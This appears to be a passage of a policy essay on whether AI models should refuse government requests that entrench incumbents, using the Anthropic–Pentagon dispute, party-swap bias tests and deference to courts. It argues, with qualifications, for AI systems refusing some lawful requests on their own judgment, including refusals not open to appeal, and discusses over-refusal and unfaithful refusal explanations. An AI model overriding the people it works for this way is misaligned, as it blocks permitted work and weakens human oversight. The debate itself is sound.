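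Two federal courts have disagreed about how the government responded. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

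Katsas's fear applies more to a model trained to identify entrenchment with Ely's test than to Anthropic's contract. A contract leaves the decision with an official, who can break the contract and defend himself in court. The model would make the decision itself when the request arrived, which is roughly what Katsas described. The developer should therefore tell a government about such a rule before selling it the model. The Department already tests each new Claude model before using it, so it could also check which requests the model refuses.

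Ely's test would support Anthropic's limit on surveillance more than its limit on weapons. How a country fights its wars is ordinary policy, even when it is dangerous, because a later government can withdraw the weapons. A supplier may still say that its product isn't safe for the job, just as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge. With surveillance, the answer depends on the purpose. Voters can end a policy of searching everyone's phone records for terrorists, but searching them for opposition organisers blocks a channel of political change. Amodei's argument about outdated law concerns what the law ought to be, and Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is stronger there.

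### Nobody elected the developer

People with very different politics make that complaint. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The law professor Gilad Abiri admires how firmly Anthropic resisted, but argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that whether AI should pick bombing targets ought not to depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Abiri replies that Anthropic wrote that rule too, and that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable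 to the people it affects.

OpenAI has the same worry about itself. It wants to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It says that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify selling tobacco.

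This is a strong argument against a model that refuses whatever it considers unjust. It is weaker against Ely's test, under which the model would also write the tobacco plan and the harsh welfare cut. To identify clear cases of entrenchment, the model mostly has to answer narrower questions, such as whether a postponed election has a new date. Those questions still take judgment, but people who disagree about tobacco or welfare can give the same answers.

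Another reply is that declining to help takes much less authority than striking down a law. Officials must stop enforcing a law that a court strikes down, but if an AI refuses to draft one, parliament can ask a lawyer to do it, and the finished law is just as binding. Lawyers are unelected too, and few people think they need a mandate to turn down a client. This reply assumes, however, that the government can find someone else to draft the law.

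### When does a refusal become a veto?

When a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd, the army loses the use of one rifle. If a single AI model runs all of the army's weapons, its refusal disables every one of them. That is welcome when the order is to shoot protesters, but a mistake by the model would also affect every weapon.

When a job needs only one willing person, a widely used model's refusal can amount to a veto in a way that one person's refusal rarely does. Suppose a governing party wants a rigged district map, and each of ten mapmakers independently has an even chance of refusing. The party fails only if all ten refuse, which has a probability of (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model to draw their maps, and it has an even chance of refusing, the party fails half the time.

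The Pentagon dispute shows how much depends on substitutes. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but replacing Claude took longer. Abiri reports that American forces still used Claude in strikes on Iran in March, despite the ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. Hegseth had allowed six months for the change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported after that deadline that the work was still under way. In October the technology chief of Palantir, a defence contractor, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir had built Claude into its own military software, so it had a reason to say the change went smoothly.

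Anthropic therefore had no lasting veto over what the Department did. But the Department depended on Claude for more than six months, and a refusal trained into the model could have stopped some work during that time.

One model's refusal achieves little if another company's model will do the job, but if every model refuses, a few developers together hold a veto that nobody gave them.

When an AI declines a government's request, the job goes back to people, so the refusal preserves an existing check on the government rather than giving the AI a new power over it. Suppose police want the names of everyone in 50,000 photographs of a protest, and the AI refuses to identify them. If each photograph takes a person three minutes, the job takes 2,500 hours, or a little over six weeks for ten people working full time. The government can still do it, but ten people now know about it, and any of them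 can refuse or tell a journalist.

That defence fails if the state no longer has the ten people. A ministry that has dismissed its legal drafters cannot write a bill that its AI refuses to write, so a mistaken refusal blocks an elected government. AI should have fewer grounds for refusal as it does more of the state's work, unless officials can appeal quickly.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. That was a reasonable way to correct a technical mistake, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute about electoral law. If officials had to appeal to the developer, its executives would judge government requests one at a time, which is close to what Michael complained about.

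It would be better to send these appeals to a public body that the requester does not control, such as an electoral commission with members from rival parties, and require it to answer within a few days. If the commission found that a proposed change to polling stations was fair, the AI would do the work. A few refusals should not be open to appeal, such as refusals to help cancel an election or jail a candidate for standing. If no people are left to do that work, those refusals are vetoes, but they are easier to justify than any other veto because the incumbent's own authority comes from an election.

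### Who writes the definition?

Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act illustrates the developer's conflict of interest. Suppose an official had asked Claude to draft the order forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions on its use. Claude could have called the order entrenchment, since a government with unrestricted AI might become harder to remove. That might have been correct, but Anthropic would have written the definition of entrenchment, trained the model that applied it and benefited from the answer.

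When a request affects its maker, an AI should disclose the interest and leave the question of entrenchment to another model or a person, much as a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court. Ely's rule about incumbents also applies to developers. If they write a definition that protects them, their assurance that it is fair deserves little weight. For example, a developer might be tempted to count a tax on AI companies as an attack on its political independence, although the tax is ordinary policy.

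Developers can also change their minds. Abiri points out that OpenAI's chief executive called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and that the company announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. If a large government customer disliked a rule against helping incumbents, keeping the rule could cost a developer far more than advertising earns.

Governments can also get rid of such rules. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Governments may not need to change the published rules, either. Abiri notes that Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, and that the company said models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it. Officials could therefore use a model trained without the rule against illegitimate power, even though that rule remained in the published constitution.

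It would be worse if a government kept the rule but rewrote the definition. For example, it might define election interference to include criticising the electoral commission and then require AI systems to refuse to help with such criticism, using a rule meant to protect the opposition to silence it. If the definition is published, the opposition can at least see the change and object.

One safeguard is to delay any change to the definition until after the next election, with an exception for urgent technical repairs. The people making the change would then be less sure of benefiting from it. The delay would do little to restrain a government confident of winning.

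Abiri wants the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans, chosen to resemble the population, to contribute principles for an AI model. Roughly half of their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and a model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions while performing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

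A panel like this is particularly well suited to defining entrenchment because its members, ordinary people chosen at random, have no seats to protect. A legislature has more democratic authority, but Ely did not trust legislators with the rules of elections because they have an interest in keeping their seats. Somebody would still need to frame the panel's questions, and a thousand Americans could not speak for Hungary. But the panel's approval would answer part of Hegseth's complaint, because the rule would no longer come only from executives.

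### Bias in the rule itself

Language models can pick up a political slant. President Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" proves nothing about Claude, but the undisputed facts in Judge Lin's order include that language models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data".

Testers who swap the party names in requests can catch a model that favours one party, but not a bias in the rule the model applies. Suppose the rule is to give extra scrutiny to any request that would make voting harder. One party often asks for stricter identity checks, and its rival often asks for longer polling hours. The model refuses 30 requests from the first party and none from the second, and swapping the party names doesn't change the results. The first party will say, with some justification, that the rule takes the other side in a real dispute about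 fraud and access.

The best reply is to make the model refuse only measures that fail the party-swap check. The model would then help draft an even-handed voter ID law, but not one that favours the types of ID its sponsors' voters carry. This narrower rule would allow some entrenchment, but the first party would have much less reason to think it partisan.

### How an AI compares with a judge

An AI is less independent than a judge, because its developer can retrain it and the government can punish the developer. Anthropic says the Pentagon's label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). American courts have a mixed record on electoral rules, but their judges can rule against a government without losing their jobs. Judge Lin ruled against the president in the Anthropic dispute, and he could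 not dismiss her for it.

Voters can remove neither the judge nor the AI, so accountability has to come from elsewhere. When a judge makes a mistake, a higher court can correct it, and the losing side knows how to appeal. An official whom an AI refuses may be able to appeal only to the company that developed it. He can buy another model, but so can an official whom the AI was right to refuse. An AI does have one practical advantage, because once the developer has found and fixed a mistake, it can correct every copy, while a judge's successor may repeat the judge's mistake.

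The largest difference is that a court can learn more of the facts, because it hears both sides and can demand documents. In a memorandum justifying the label, Michael warned that Claude could contain hidden "backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it in the middle of a war. In court, Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government produced no evidence that it did. An AI that had read only the memorandum would not have known this. An AI asked to help an incumbent is usually in that position, because it doesn't hear from the people the request would harm. But it does see the request before the harm occurs, whereas a court may rule years later.

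An AI's explanation of a refusal may not describe what caused it, even though the AI seems better than a judge at giving reasons because it can explain every refusal immediately. Judges have noticed this problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing in Washington. Nobody can observe a judge's thinking either, but a judge's published reasons still constrain her, because lawyers will quote them in the next case and a dissenting colleague may expose their weaknesses, as Judge Karen Henderson did at the hearing when she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic.

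An AI's reasons are easier to test than a judge's in one respect, because an auditor can give an AI the same request again with one fact changed and no memory of the first, which nobody can do with a judge. If the auditor removes only the fact the AI cited for refusing and the AI still refuses, it gave the wrong reason.

An AI should generally defer to independent courts and election authorities on questions they have decided. They know more about the facts, and they have a public authority that no developer can give a model. But a ruling that lets an act stand, like *Rucho*, may not decide whether the act is fair.

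Deference also requires somebody to decide when a court has stopped being independent. The model should not decide this during a conversation, because it could dismiss any ruling that conflicted with its own assessment as the work of a captured court. Outsiders can check whether one party chose most of the judges, whether the government recently changed the court's size or retirement age, and whether the court still rules against the government on matters the government cares about.

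Even these signs may not show clearly when an AI should stop deferring to a court, because capturing a court can take years, as it did in Hungary. An AI that stopped deferring to the Hungarian court in 2010 would have ignored it while it was still independent, and one that never stopped would have accepted rulings from judges Orbán had chosen. In Europe, the Venice Commission could give an opinion on when to stop, but the United States has no similar body that both parties would trust.
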